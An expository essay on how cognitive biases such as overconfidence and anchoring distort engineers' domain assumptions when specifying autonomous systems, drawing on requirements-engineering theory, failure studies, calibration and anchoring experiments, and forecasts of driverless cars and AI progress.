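# Cognitive biases in engineers' predictions about autonomous systems, and the faulty requirements that follow

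## What is a requirement, and where do predictions enter it?

In requirements engineering, engineers work out what a system has to achieve, write it down, and check that the written version will serve the people who need the system. For an autonomous system, which senses its surroundings and acts without a person directing each step, much of this work is prediction. Long before a delivery robot or a self-driving car goes into service, engineers have to predict how fast other vehicles will approach it and whether the person supervising it will be paying attention. These predictions go into the design as numbers and rules. If one is wrong, the machine can meet every written requirement and still injure someone.

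Some wrong answers are due to chance, but others may come from a cognitive bias, a systematic error of judgement that recurs across people and occasions. When several engineers compare their estimates, chance errors partly cancel, but an error they all share remains.

Engineers often use "the requirements" to mean several different things, which have to be separated to find where a design depends on a prediction. "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), by the computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, separates them. It distinguishes the machine, which is the computer-based thing that the project will build, from the environment, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a page of course notes on the paper, defines as the portion of the real world relevant to the project. A requirement (R) concerns only the environment and describes what must be true there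 once the system is in use. A specification (S) describes what the machine must do, in terms of what it can sense and control. A domain assumption is a belief about the world or its people that must be true if meeting the specification is to satisfy the requirement. W (for "world") stands for all the domain assumptions together.

The three fit together in one condition:

$$W, S \vdash R$$

The symbol ⊢ stands for provability, so if the world behaves as W describes and the machine does what S prescribes, R must hold. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) explains that, for Zave and Jackson, requirements work on a given R is complete once engineers have found a W and an S that satisfy the condition. What remains is largely the technical job of building S. Zave and Jackson also want the specification to be consistent with itself and with the environment, a point that *Requirements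 Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (2015) includes in its restatement. Consistency matters because anything follows from contradictory premises, so every requirement would be provable from an inconsistent W and S.

A proof of this kind shows that R follows from W, but not that W is true. Jackson's definition, quoted in *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development* (2021), describes the statements about the environment as conditions that we "know to be true irrespective of the properties and behavior of the machine". When a machine will share a public road with other people two years from now, engineers are mostly forecasting these conditions rather than stating what they know.

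### A robot that crosses the road

Suppose a company is designing a small robot that delivers parcels and crosses streets by itself. The requirement is that no vehicle strikes the robot while it crosses. Crossing takes 4 seconds. The specification is that the robot may start crossing only when no vehicle is within 60 metres. One domain assumption is that cars approach at 13.4 metres per second, about 30 miles per hour.

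At that speed a car covers about 54 metres (13.4 × 4) while the robot is in the road. The nearest car the rule permits is 60 metres away, so the robot reaches the far side with about 6 metres to spare. W and S therefore entail R, and a reviewer who checks the reasoning will find no mistake in it.

Now a car approaches at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles per hour, and is 70 metres away when the robot sets off, which the rule allows. The car reaches the robot's path 3.5 seconds later, while the robot is still in the road, and hits it unless the driver brakes. The software has no bug. The robot met S, but R failed because W was false. The 60-metre rule is a misaligned requirement, meaning a written requirement or specification that a system can satisfy without meeting the need behind it.

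The rule also has only a small margin. It works as long as the car's speed multiplied by the robot's crossing time stays below 60 metres. With a 4-second crossing, it fails at 15 metres per second, only 12 per cent above the assumed speed. At the assumed 13.4 metres per second, a car covers 60 metres in about 4.5 seconds, so a robot that takes 5 seconds because of a heavy parcel or a wet surface is in danger even when every driver keeps to 30 mph.

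The figure of 13.4 may well have come from a road sign. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) separates prescriptive statements, about what someone should make true, from descriptive ones, about what is true of the environment. A speed limit is prescriptive. An engineer who copies it into W has treated a rule about how people should drive as a prediction of how they do drive. Textbook writers disagree about whether assumptions are prescriptive or descriptive. Axel van Lamsweerde generally treats them as prescriptive statements about parts of the environment, while Zave and Jackson count them as descriptive knowledge. Only the descriptive reading helps the robot, because a speeding car does the same damage whoever is at fault.

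### What engineers have to predict

Each prediction in W is about the environment, the machine's performance, the people involved, or the scale of use. The environment includes car speeds, rain, parked vans that hide oncoming traffic, and the width of the road.

The robot's own performance belongs under "world" because, in Zave and Jackson's scheme, the machine is only the computer, which depends on the robot's sensors and wheels. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* shows a similar dependence in van Lamsweerde's standard example, the door control of a train, where the software's behaviour ensures the system requirement only together with assumptions about the sensor and the actuator. The robot's program can respond only to vehicles that its sensors detect. If they miss a dark car at 55 metres in the rain, a correct program will still send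 the robot out. The 4-second crossing is also a prediction about the robot's performance.

Predictions about people cover drivers, pedestrians, and whoever supervises the machine. Their behavior is hard to describe "irrespective of the machine" because people adapt to it. Drivers who learn that the robots always wait may stop slowing down for them, and a description of drivers that was accurate before the robots arrived would then be false.

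Scale is the easiest of the four to overlook. If one crossing in 10,000 coincides with a car that is too fast and at the wrong distance, ten robots making 20 crossings a day each will meet that case about once in 50 days. A thousand robots will meet it about twice a day, so it is no longer rare enough to ignore, even though the road and the robot haven't changed.

Engineers can reduce what they have to predict by stating an operational design domain, the conditions (roads, weather, speeds, traffic) in which an automated system is meant to work. The company could confine its robot to dry streets with a 30-mile-per-hour limit. This shrinks W but doesn't empty it, because people speed on such streets too, and the robot has to detect when rain begins. For those moments it needs a fallback, which is what a system does, or whom it relies on, when it cannot continue as normal. The robot could wait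 at the kerb and call a remote operator, but this depends on a further prediction that the operator will answer and will understand the situation in time.

Verification checks that the system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification serves the real need. *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight*, a survey of lost and damaged missions, describes these as building the product right and building the right product. To verify the robot, a tester places one car at 59 metres and another at 61 and confirms that the robot waits for the first and goes for the second, which it does. To validate the rule, somebody has to measure how fast cars travel on the road. In *A reference model for requirements engineering*, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) teach the relation between W, S and R as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula". The name is apt because validation should reveal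 a false W. Whether it does depends on what the validators know about roads and drivers; *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a mapping of the research literature, describes requirement validation as highly dependent on domain knowledge.

No amount of such knowledge completes W for a machine on open roads. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, argue that developers of automated vehicles cannot foresee every situation their systems will meet, whether or not the software uses machine learning. They want developers to document their assumptions about the operating context and to keep checking and updating them while the system is in use. In severe cases, they add, a good safety culture means grounding the fleet until the problem is fixed. Two decades earlier, the spacecraft engineers Lutz and Mikulski wrote in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery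 in High-Integrity Systems* that people too often act as if discovery could stop at the requirements phase, when for complicated systems it continues into deployment and beyond. If they are right, an autonomous vehicle never quite reaches the point at which Zave and Jackson call requirements work complete.

### Four names for ways a prediction goes wrong

Overconfidence is being more certain than one's accuracy warrants. In numerical estimates it leads to ranges that are too narrow, which psychologists call overprecision. They detect it by measuring calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of judgements that prove right. For example, an engineer whose "90 per cent certain" ranges contain the true value only half the time is badly calibrated.

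Anchoring is the tendency to keep later judgements close to the first number or proposal seen, even an irrelevant one. Once a draft gives a figure of 60 metres, reviewers may debate 55 or 65 and never consider 100.

Fixation is staying close to an example, an earlier design or a given list of requirements when an alternative would work better. A team that used to build warehouse robots might reuse a sensor layout that suited forklifts moving at walking pace.

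Problem framing is the choice of which situations, people, aims and failures count as part of the design problem. An incomplete frame is hard for the engineers using it to notice, because they don't predict how a road user will behave if they never listed that road user. An incomplete frame contributed to the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

All four could plausibly distort W. In *Requirements Engineering, Human Factors*, Magazinius (2012) went through a list of known biases and assigned the relevant ones to stages of requirements work. Anchoring, for instance, can enter when something an engineer hears in one interview shapes the questions in the next. Her suggestions for debiasing (any training, prompt or procedure meant to reduce a cognitive bias) include drawing up a checklist before the interview and wiping earlier sketches off the whiteboard.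 She reasoned about where biases could enter but did not measure how often they do.

### How often serious failures begin in requirements

The two best-known counts of how often serious failures start with requirements are now historical. Robyn Lutz published the first in 1993, on the software of the Voyager and Galileo space probes. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a review with the same title as her paper, gives the figures. Lutz studied errors found during integration and system testing, and counted an error as safety-related if its effects were potentially significant or catastrophic. She found 87 such errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. For each safety-related error, she traced the fault in the program, the human error that caused it, and the flaw in the process that made the human error likely.

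In about half the cases (52 per cent on Voyager, 47 on Galileo) the function was present in the software but behaved wrongly. The main human error behind such faults was a failure to recognise or understand the requirements. Missing requirements were involved in nearly half of the safety-related errors in recognising requirements, which are a subset of the full 209. Lutz also looked at errors without safety consequences and found that they more often went back to the design phase. Wrong values in a condition or limit, which would include the robot's 60 metres, had a 73 per cent chance of being safety-related. One of her recommendations was to identify safety-critical hazards early in the requirements work. This is a task for hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways in which a system could cause harm.

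Testers caught the errors Lutz studied before they reached space. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, looked instead at 34 incidents involving control systems, mostly industrial, and classified each by the phase of the system's life in which its primary cause arose. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the shares as 44 per cent for inadequate specification (15 of the 34 incidents), 20 per cent for changes after commissioning, 15 per cent each for design and implementation and for operation and maintenance, and 6 per cent for installation and commissioning.

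That figure comes from the 1995 edition of HSE's *Out of control*, and the 2003 edition keeps the incident analysis unchanged, though people still quote the figure as current. The book's purpose was to show through case studies that obvious defects could have been prevented, so its incidents are not a random sample of failures. Even a random sample of 34 incidents would leave the true share anywhere from a little under 30 to about 60 per cent.

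A more recent study from NASA, Lorraine Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, categorized 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023 that had led to death, loss of a mission, lost time or money, or a close call. Nine in ten were in aerospace. Prokop's teams judged that added code could have averted 40 per cent of the incidents, and fewer than a fifth were programming mistakes in the ordinary sense. The 40 per cent is the nearest thing to an update of Lutz. Prokop writes that one could equate missing code with missing requirements, but that real requirements documents are far less detailed than that would take. For example, when the computers of F-22 fighters failed as the aircraft crossed the international date line in 2007, the fault could be traced to a missing requirement about the date line or to the lack of a realistic test flight. The teams' judgements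 were also subjective and made in hindsight. They attributed 16 per cent of the incidents to things that nobody could have discovered beforehand with reasonable effort, and they included the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 in that group, which is debatable.

A 2013 article in a NASA magazine reports a similar finding. An internal review traced most of 130 root causes to poor understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface, and a minority to coding errors. The article groups requirements and design together, so it gives no separate share for either.

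The four counts use different samples and different rules, so averaging them would be a mistake. In all four, though, a large part of serious software trouble starts before anyone writes code, in what people believed or failed to ask about the system and its surroundings. None of the four classifies its cases by bias, so they don't show how often bias led to those beliefs. Lutz traced the safety-related interface faults overwhelmingly to poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers, with undocumented hardware behaviour as a contributing flaw. A programmer who hasn't been told how a sensor behaves can write a false assumption into the software without being biased. Prokop leaves root causes to later work, and the candidates she names include unknown physics and a lack of time or resources.

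## How often are engineers' confident predictions wrong?

To tell whether engineers were overconfident, researchers need many predictions that each have a stated confidence and a true answer to compare them with. Counts of failures can't show overconfidence, and neither can one wrong prediction. If an engineer gives a 90 per cent range for the speed of approaching cars and the true speed lies outside it, this may be one of the ten misses in a hundred that the engineer allowed for.

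Researchers therefore measure calibration over a set of predictions, counting how many of a person's 90 per cent ranges contain the true value. About 18 out of 20 should. A well-calibrated person will get 16 or fewer by chance about one time in eight, but 14 or fewer only about one time in a hundred. The same method works for events. Those that a forecaster calls 10 per cent likely should happen about one time in ten. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed the tests of this kind that psychologists had run by the mid-1970s.

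*The trouble with overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three meanings of "overconfidence" in this research. Overestimation is thinking one's performance is better than it is, as when a team believes its software detects 99 out of 100 pedestrians but it detects 95. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high relative to others, as when engineers assume that a rival's crash could not happen to their own car. Overprecision is being too sure of one's estimates, which shows in ranges that are too narrow.

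People can make one of these errors while making the opposite of another. Moore and Healy report that on difficult tasks, people overestimate how well they did but wrongly believe that they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their performance but wrongly believe that they did better than others. Overprecision appears to be the most persistent of the three errors. It also matters most for a safety margin, because an engineer can be right about the average, or even pessimistic about it, and still leave too little room for error.

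A company may not be able to identify generally overconfident engineers and overrule them. Li (2024) tested people on baseball forecasts, reasoning puzzles and guesses of weight, and found that overestimation and overplacement were not stable from one task to another. Overprecision might be stable, depending on how researchers measure it.

### Embankments and software projects

In an exercise published in 1976, Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers to predict how high an embankment could be built before the clay beneath it failed. Each also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it.

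If the seven had been well calibrated and their errors independent, this would happen once in 128 tries. The errors were probably not independent, since the engineers were predicting the same embankment and had learned much the same soil mechanics, so the exercise is weaker evidence about individual engineers than "none out of seven" suggests. But correlated errors are worse for a design review than independent ones, because a company that consults seven experts is hoping that their errors will cancel.

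Software effort is easier to study because every project leaves a record of the hours it took. Estimators often express their uncertainty as a prediction interval, which Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken define in *Better Sure than Safe?* as a minimum and maximum effort for a given level of confidence. In an experiment by Jørgensen and Teigen, 12 software professionals each gave 90 per cent intervals for 30 completed maintenance tasks, 360 intervals in all. They could consult a small database of similar projects, and they learned the actual effort after each estimate.

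The intervals contained the actual effort 64 per cent of the time on the first ten tasks, 70 per cent on the next ten and 81 per cent on the last ten. Misses were thus more than three times as common at the start as the professionals' stated confidence implied, and still nearly twice as common after 20 rounds of immediate feedback. The sample was only twelve people, and they were estimating hours of work, not braking distances. But the immediate feedback made conditions favourable. Weather forecasters, who learn the next day whether it rained, are well calibrated about rain, whereas an engineer who specifies a vehicle rarely gets even one round of feedback before committing to a design.

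Jørgensen found that software professionals tended to see a too-narrow range for an effort estimate as a sign of competence and trustworthiness, even when they knew that the actual effort had fallen outside it. An estimator who gives a range wide enough to reflect the real uncertainty may therefore make a worse impression than a colleague who gives a narrow, wrong one. Over-precise single figures, such as 975 hours where 1,000 would do, had the opposite effect to narrow ranges when they proved inaccurate.

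Jørgensen argues in *Realism in Assessment of Effort Estimation Uncertainty* that the wording of the question also matters, because asking for a minimum and a maximum encourages over-optimism. He proposes that somebody other than the estimator choose the values that matter for the plan, then ask the estimator how likely the effort is to exceed them. For a vehicle, this would mean asking "How likely is it to need more than 32.5 metres to stop?" instead of "What range do you expect?"

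### What a narrow range does to a safety margin

Suppose an engineer is 90 per cent sure that a vehicle's stopping distance will be between 20 and 30 metres, and the design allows 32.5 metres. The 2.5 metres between the top of that range and the limit looks like a comfortable margin.

Assume that the engineer's uncertainty follows a normal distribution centred on 25 metres. In such a distribution, 90 per cent of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre. The range extends 5 metres either way, so the implied standard deviation is

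$$\sigma = \frac{5}{1.645} \approx 3.04 \text{ metres}$$

The limit is 7.5 metres above the centre, or about 2.47 standard deviations. The chance of exceeding it is about 0.7 per cent.

Now suppose that ranges of this kind contain the truth only 60 per cent of the time, slightly less often than in the first ten tasks of Jørgensen and Teigen's experiment. The same 5 metres then correspond to only 0.842 standard deviations:

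$$\sigma = \frac{5}{0.842} \approx 5.94 \text{ metres}$$

The limit is now 1.26 standard deviations above the centre, and the chance of exceeding it is about 10 per cent, about 15 times the 0.7 per cent implied by the engineer's range. The design would have to allow nearly 40 metres to bring the chance back to 0.7 per cent. Even if the ranges contain the true value 81 per cent of the time, as they did after 20 rounds of feedback, the chance is still about 2.5 per cent.

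This holds even if the engineer is not optimistic about the brakes, since the estimate stays at 25 metres throughout. Optimism raises the chance of exceeding the limit further, to about 18 per cent if the estimate should have been 27 metres and the ranges contain the truth 60 per cent of the time.

The effect of the 10 per cent on the road depends on where the uncertainty comes from. If stopping distance varies between stops, because of wet leaves or worn tyres, then about one stop in ten is too long. If the engineer is instead unsure of something fixed, such as how well the brakes work with a full load, there is a 10 per cent chance that every fully loaded vehicle in the fleet will overrun the limit at every stop.

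### The odds of losing a Space Shuttle

Managers are sometimes more overconfident than engineers. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 Space Shuttle Challenger accident. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, notes that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers gave the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

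NASA flew the Shuttle 110 more times after Challenger and lost one more, Columbia, in 2003. If the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 per flight had been right, the chance of losing at least one Shuttle in those 110 flights would have been about 1 in 900. With the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, it would have been about 2 in 3. One loss is too few to distinguish odds of 1 in 100 from 1 in 50 or 1 in 200, and NASA made changes after Challenger that should have made the Shuttle safer, but the loss does make the managers' figure very hard to believe.

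The people in the organisation who were closest to the hardware knew about the danger. Whether the managers sincerely believed their figure is a separate question, partly about incentives.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

In 2025, METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial of AI tools for programming. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent. Economists and machine-learning researchers forecast savings of nearly 40 per cent.

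Developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI. Afterwards they still believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster, which Dubach (2026) describes as a 39-point perception gap. They had forecast a speedup before starting, and doing the work barely corrected that error. This matters for requirements because teams often settle a disputed domain assumption by asking people with experience. These developers had relevant experience, but they had never timed their work against a comparison group.

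The trial is evidence about prediction, but it is weak evidence of how AI tools affect developers' speed now, because its data come from February to June 2025 and the tools have improved greatly since. METR (2026) began a new experiment in August 2025 with a larger pool of developers, but considers the results unreliable because more developers declined to take part rather than work without AI. Their absence probably makes the measured speed-up too low. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR as saying that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, though METR's data were only very weak evidence of how much.

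*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speed-up of 6 per cent across the whole sample and 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers may have had some sense of where AI would help, even if they misjudged how much. An engineer setting a numerical limit also needs to judge the amount correctly.

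Self-reported gains from AI have meanwhile grown much larger. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated that AI had already increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, when METR's trial was finding a slowdown. Both findings could be right, because the trial had different participants and measured speed rather than value. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey, possibly because they had the earlier gap between belief and measurement in mind.

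### Driverless cars came later than forecast

Forecasts about driverless cars concern a whole technology, so they depend on many predictions at once. Several prominent ones had dates attached.

| Forecast | Made | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google: ordinary people will be able to experience self-driving cars | 2012 | 2017 | Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
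| Ford: a high-volume car for ride services, with no steering wheel or pedals | 2016 | 2021 | Ford missed the date, and its self-driving partner Argo AI shut down in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft: most Lyft rides will be in autonomous cars | 2016 | 2021 | Human drivers still provided nearly all rides in 2021 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla: more than a million robotaxis on the road | 2019 | 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

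All four predictions were too early. Brin's came closest, missing by about three years for people in one metropolitan area. The technology did arrive, and by the spring of 2025 Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week. The forecasters mainly underestimated how long it would take to get from a car that handles ordinary traffic to one that needs no backup driver on board for unusual situations.

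These four forecasts are famous partly because they failed, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. The people who made them also had an incentive to impress investors. Still, a forecast date can affect a design, because a team that expects to remove the human supervisor within two years has less reason to spend money on making that supervisor's job workable.

Some experts were too pessimistic about automation. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be extremely hard to program. Six years later, Google announced that its self-driving test cars had covered more than 140,000 miles.

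### AI forecasts have often been too slow

Forecasts of AI progress have been wrong in both directions, which suggests that optimism about technology does not explain most of the errors. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scores an older survey of AI experts and finds that six milestones came later than predicted and six came earlier. Recent forecasts have tended to underestimate progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of results and finds that the public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

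Mathematics produced the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a more optimistic median forecast of a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. In October 2026 Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, although formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. According to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International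 Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

One surprise at 7 per cent is weak evidence of poor calibration, since about one in 14 such outcomes should happen even to a well-calibrated forecaster. Several are stronger evidence, but these all depended on the same pace of progress, so, like the seven embankment ranges, they are not independent. Todd's formal forecasts are a more direct test. Three of the five fell within his stated intervals, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, he expected AI to score 32 per cent by the end of 2026. It had reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He says he often set his forecasts halfway between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one, which resembles anchoring.

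Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecast was mostly right for benchmarks related to AI research. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years, overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put actual progress on its quantitative measures at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later at about 75 per cent.

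Much of the disagreement comes from which measure people choose. METR's time horizon, a common one, is the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes at a given success rate. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3 to 3.5 hours at 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. According to Todd, AI had reached 3 hours by April. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that such benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. Naam reports that on real work inside OpenAI, the horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Forecasters could therefore underestimate progress on the benchmark while overestimating it on real work. Engineers face the same problem when they use a sensor's test score to predict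 its performance on the street.

In November 2026 several forecasters moved their dates sharply earlier. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had already done so once that year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident because they had improved their model and evidence.

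Twelve weeks later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. This means roughly an AI so good at research that a company would choose it, with no human researchers, over the best human team without AI. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50 per cent. The group also gave a chance of between 35 and 65 per cent that AI would beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. The same month, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts said superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

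The AI Futures Project made this change mainly because of a METR report on the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

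These are revised forecasts, and nobody can compare them with outcomes yet. The 1.7 is also an estimate. METR would not have been surprised by a true overall figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and a figure at the low end would have departed much less from the August model's forecast. Outsiders can't easily narrow that range because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). If 2028 begins without a superhuman AI researcher, the August forecast will look more accurate than the November one.

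## How do first numbers and earlier designs steer requirements?

When engineers make a prediction, such as how large a gap in traffic a delivery robot needs, they usually already have a figure from a draft, a customer's budget or a limit from an earlier product. Any of these can act as an anchor, and so can a number that carries no information. In a famous experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 in front of each participant. They asked whether African countries made up a larger or smaller percentage of the United Nations than the number on the wheel, and then asked for the percentage itself. Jorge Aranda's 2005 thesis on software estimation gives the median answers as 25 for people whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45 for people whose wheel stopped at 65.

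### Three explanations of anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the number they are given, move towards values that seem more plausible, and stop too soon. If this is right, answers should fall at the edge of the plausible range nearest that number, so anchoring should be weak when people already know the answer within narrow limits. People with more time and a good reason to keep adjusting should also get closer to the truth.

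Another explanation is selective recall. An engineer who considers whether 60 metres could be enough thinks of evidence that it is, such as quiet streets and drivers who brake early, and judges from that one-sided sample. If this explanation is right, a number has the most effect when people consider it as a possible answer. Thinking harder helps little if it only brings up more of the same evidence, but deliberately looking for reasons the number is wrong should help.

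People may also treat the number as information from whoever supplied it. Customers don't usually mention figures at random, so a guess of two months may mean the customer has a small system in mind. If so, the effect should be strong when the source is knowledgeable, weak when the source is ignorant, and absent when the number comes from a wheel of fortune. Following a number that is informative is reasonable and not a bias.

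The wheel experiment shows that the last explanation can't account for all anchoring, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two. Harris and Speekenbrink (2016), in *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring*, write that several processes might produce anchoring, either together or in different situations.

### What a customer's guess does to an estimate

In Aranda's own experiment, also reported in a 2005 paper with Steve Easterbrook, 23 participants estimated how many months it would take to build an application for analysing foreign trade statistics. Most were graduate students in computer science. Everyone read the same ten-page requirements report and three-page project description, except for one passage. In that passage, a manager at the client, who admitted to having no experience with software projects, either guessed 2 months, guessed 20 months, or left the estimate to the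 participants.

In *The Impact of Customer Expectation on Software Development Effort Estimates*, Jørgensen and Sjøberg (2004) found that a customer's stated expectation shifted estimates for a short programming task. In *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen (2008) describes a similar experiment with software professionals at a seminar and a later one with 46 outsourcing companies. At the seminar, one group read that the customer thought 50 hours was reasonable, while another group read the same statement with 1,000 hours. Both groups also read that the customer knew very little about the effort involved and that the customer's expectation must not influence their estimates.

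| Experiment | Low number | No number | High number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aranda (means, in months) | Told 2: estimated 6.8 (9 people) | 8.3 (6 people) | Told 20: estimated 17.4 (8 people) |
| Jørgensen, seminar (means, in hours) | Told 50: estimated 99 | 456 | Told 1,000: estimated 555 |
| Jørgensen, 46 companies (medians, in hours) | Told about 100: estimated 724 (23 companies) | 956 (23 companies) | Not tested |

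None of the professionals at the seminar felt that the customer's figure had influenced them much, and most said it hadn't influenced them at all. Jørgensen gives no group sizes for this experiment, but a gap between 99 and 555 hours for the same system is hard to reconcile with their answers. A review chair therefore can't find out whether a draft figure has anchored a team by asking the team.

Experience didn't protect Aranda's participants from anchoring either. The 13 who had estimated real projects gave means of 7.8, 9.0 and 17.8 months, close to those of the whole sample. Participants also stated how far off they might be, but these ranges shifted along with their estimates. The upper limits of those who had read "2 months" averaged 8.7 months, below the 12.8-month average for the lower limits of those who had read "20 months".

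A question can also contain an anchor. Erik Løhre, who published *Numerical anchors and their strong effects on software development effort estimates* (2016) with Jørgensen, studied 381 professional developers for a doctoral thesis. According to Science Norway, a group that was asked whether a job would take less than 10 hours then estimated 30. A project manager who asks "Can the robot cross in under four seconds?" may similarly anchor the answer.

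The experiment with 46 companies is the best guide to how large the effect is in practice. Jørgensen hired companies in 12 countries and paid each about 1,500 dollars on average to estimate five projects. The companies didn't know they were in an experiment, and they had no reason to estimate low to win a contract, because they knew they wouldn't be invited to build the systems. For one project, half of the companies read that the preliminary budget was 10,000 dollars, or about 100 hours of work. The specification added that this budget wasn't based on any knowledge of the cost and that the client would extend it if necessary.

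One way to compare the experiments is to ask how far the number moved people from the estimate they would otherwise have given:

$$\text{pull} = \frac{E_0 - E_1}{E_0 - A}$$

Here $E_0$ is the estimate without the number, $E_1$ the estimate with it, and $A$ the number. A pull of 0 means the number had no effect, and 1 means people adopted it. The low figure had a pull of 0.88 at the seminar (357 of a possible 406 hours) but 0.27 among the paid companies (232 of 856). The companies had more time and relevant experience and were estimating a different system, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences weakened the effect.

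Neither high nor low numbers consistently had the stronger pull. In Aranda's experiment, the pull was 0.78 for the high number and 0.24 for the low one, and the low-number group didn't differ significantly from the group given no number. At the seminar, the high number had a pull of only 0.18. Aranda suggests that estimators may be optimistic by default, so a low number changes their estimates little, but the seminar result doesn't fit this explanation.

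All of these experiments measured effort, and the same percentages may not apply to safety limits, but they give a sense of scale. Suppose an engineer working without a draft would require a clear distance of 100 metres for the robot, but the draft contains a figure of 60. With a pull of 0.27, the engineer would settle on about 89 metres, and with 0.88, about 65. A car at 20 metres per second covers 80 metres during the four-second crossing, so only the 89-metre requirement would keep the robot safe.

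A schedule can act as an anchor, as the companies' estimates for another project show. Companies that read that the client expected the system within three weeks gave a median estimate of 142 hours, against 214 for the others. Jørgensen points out that a tight deadline should, if anything, raise the effort. Changing the layout had little effect on the companies. Their median estimate was 295 hours when the text filled 3 pages and 330 when the same text filled 12. In an earlier experiment, students' estimates rose from 117 to 173 hours when the text was spread over seven pages instead of one.

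Trust in the speaker alone does not easily explain these findings, since both the seminar participants and the companies had been told that the figure was uninformed. Another possible explanation is a wish to please. Aranda thought it unlikely in the 2005 experiment, because participants only read the manager's guess and had nothing to gain by agreeing with it. Jørgensen and Stein Grimstad later tested this question on hundreds of paid developers from several countries. According to It Will Never Work in Theory (2012), they proposed that people who define themselves more through their relationships search harder for indirect messages and find irrelevant context harder to ignore. Such a developer might read a customer's guess as a request.

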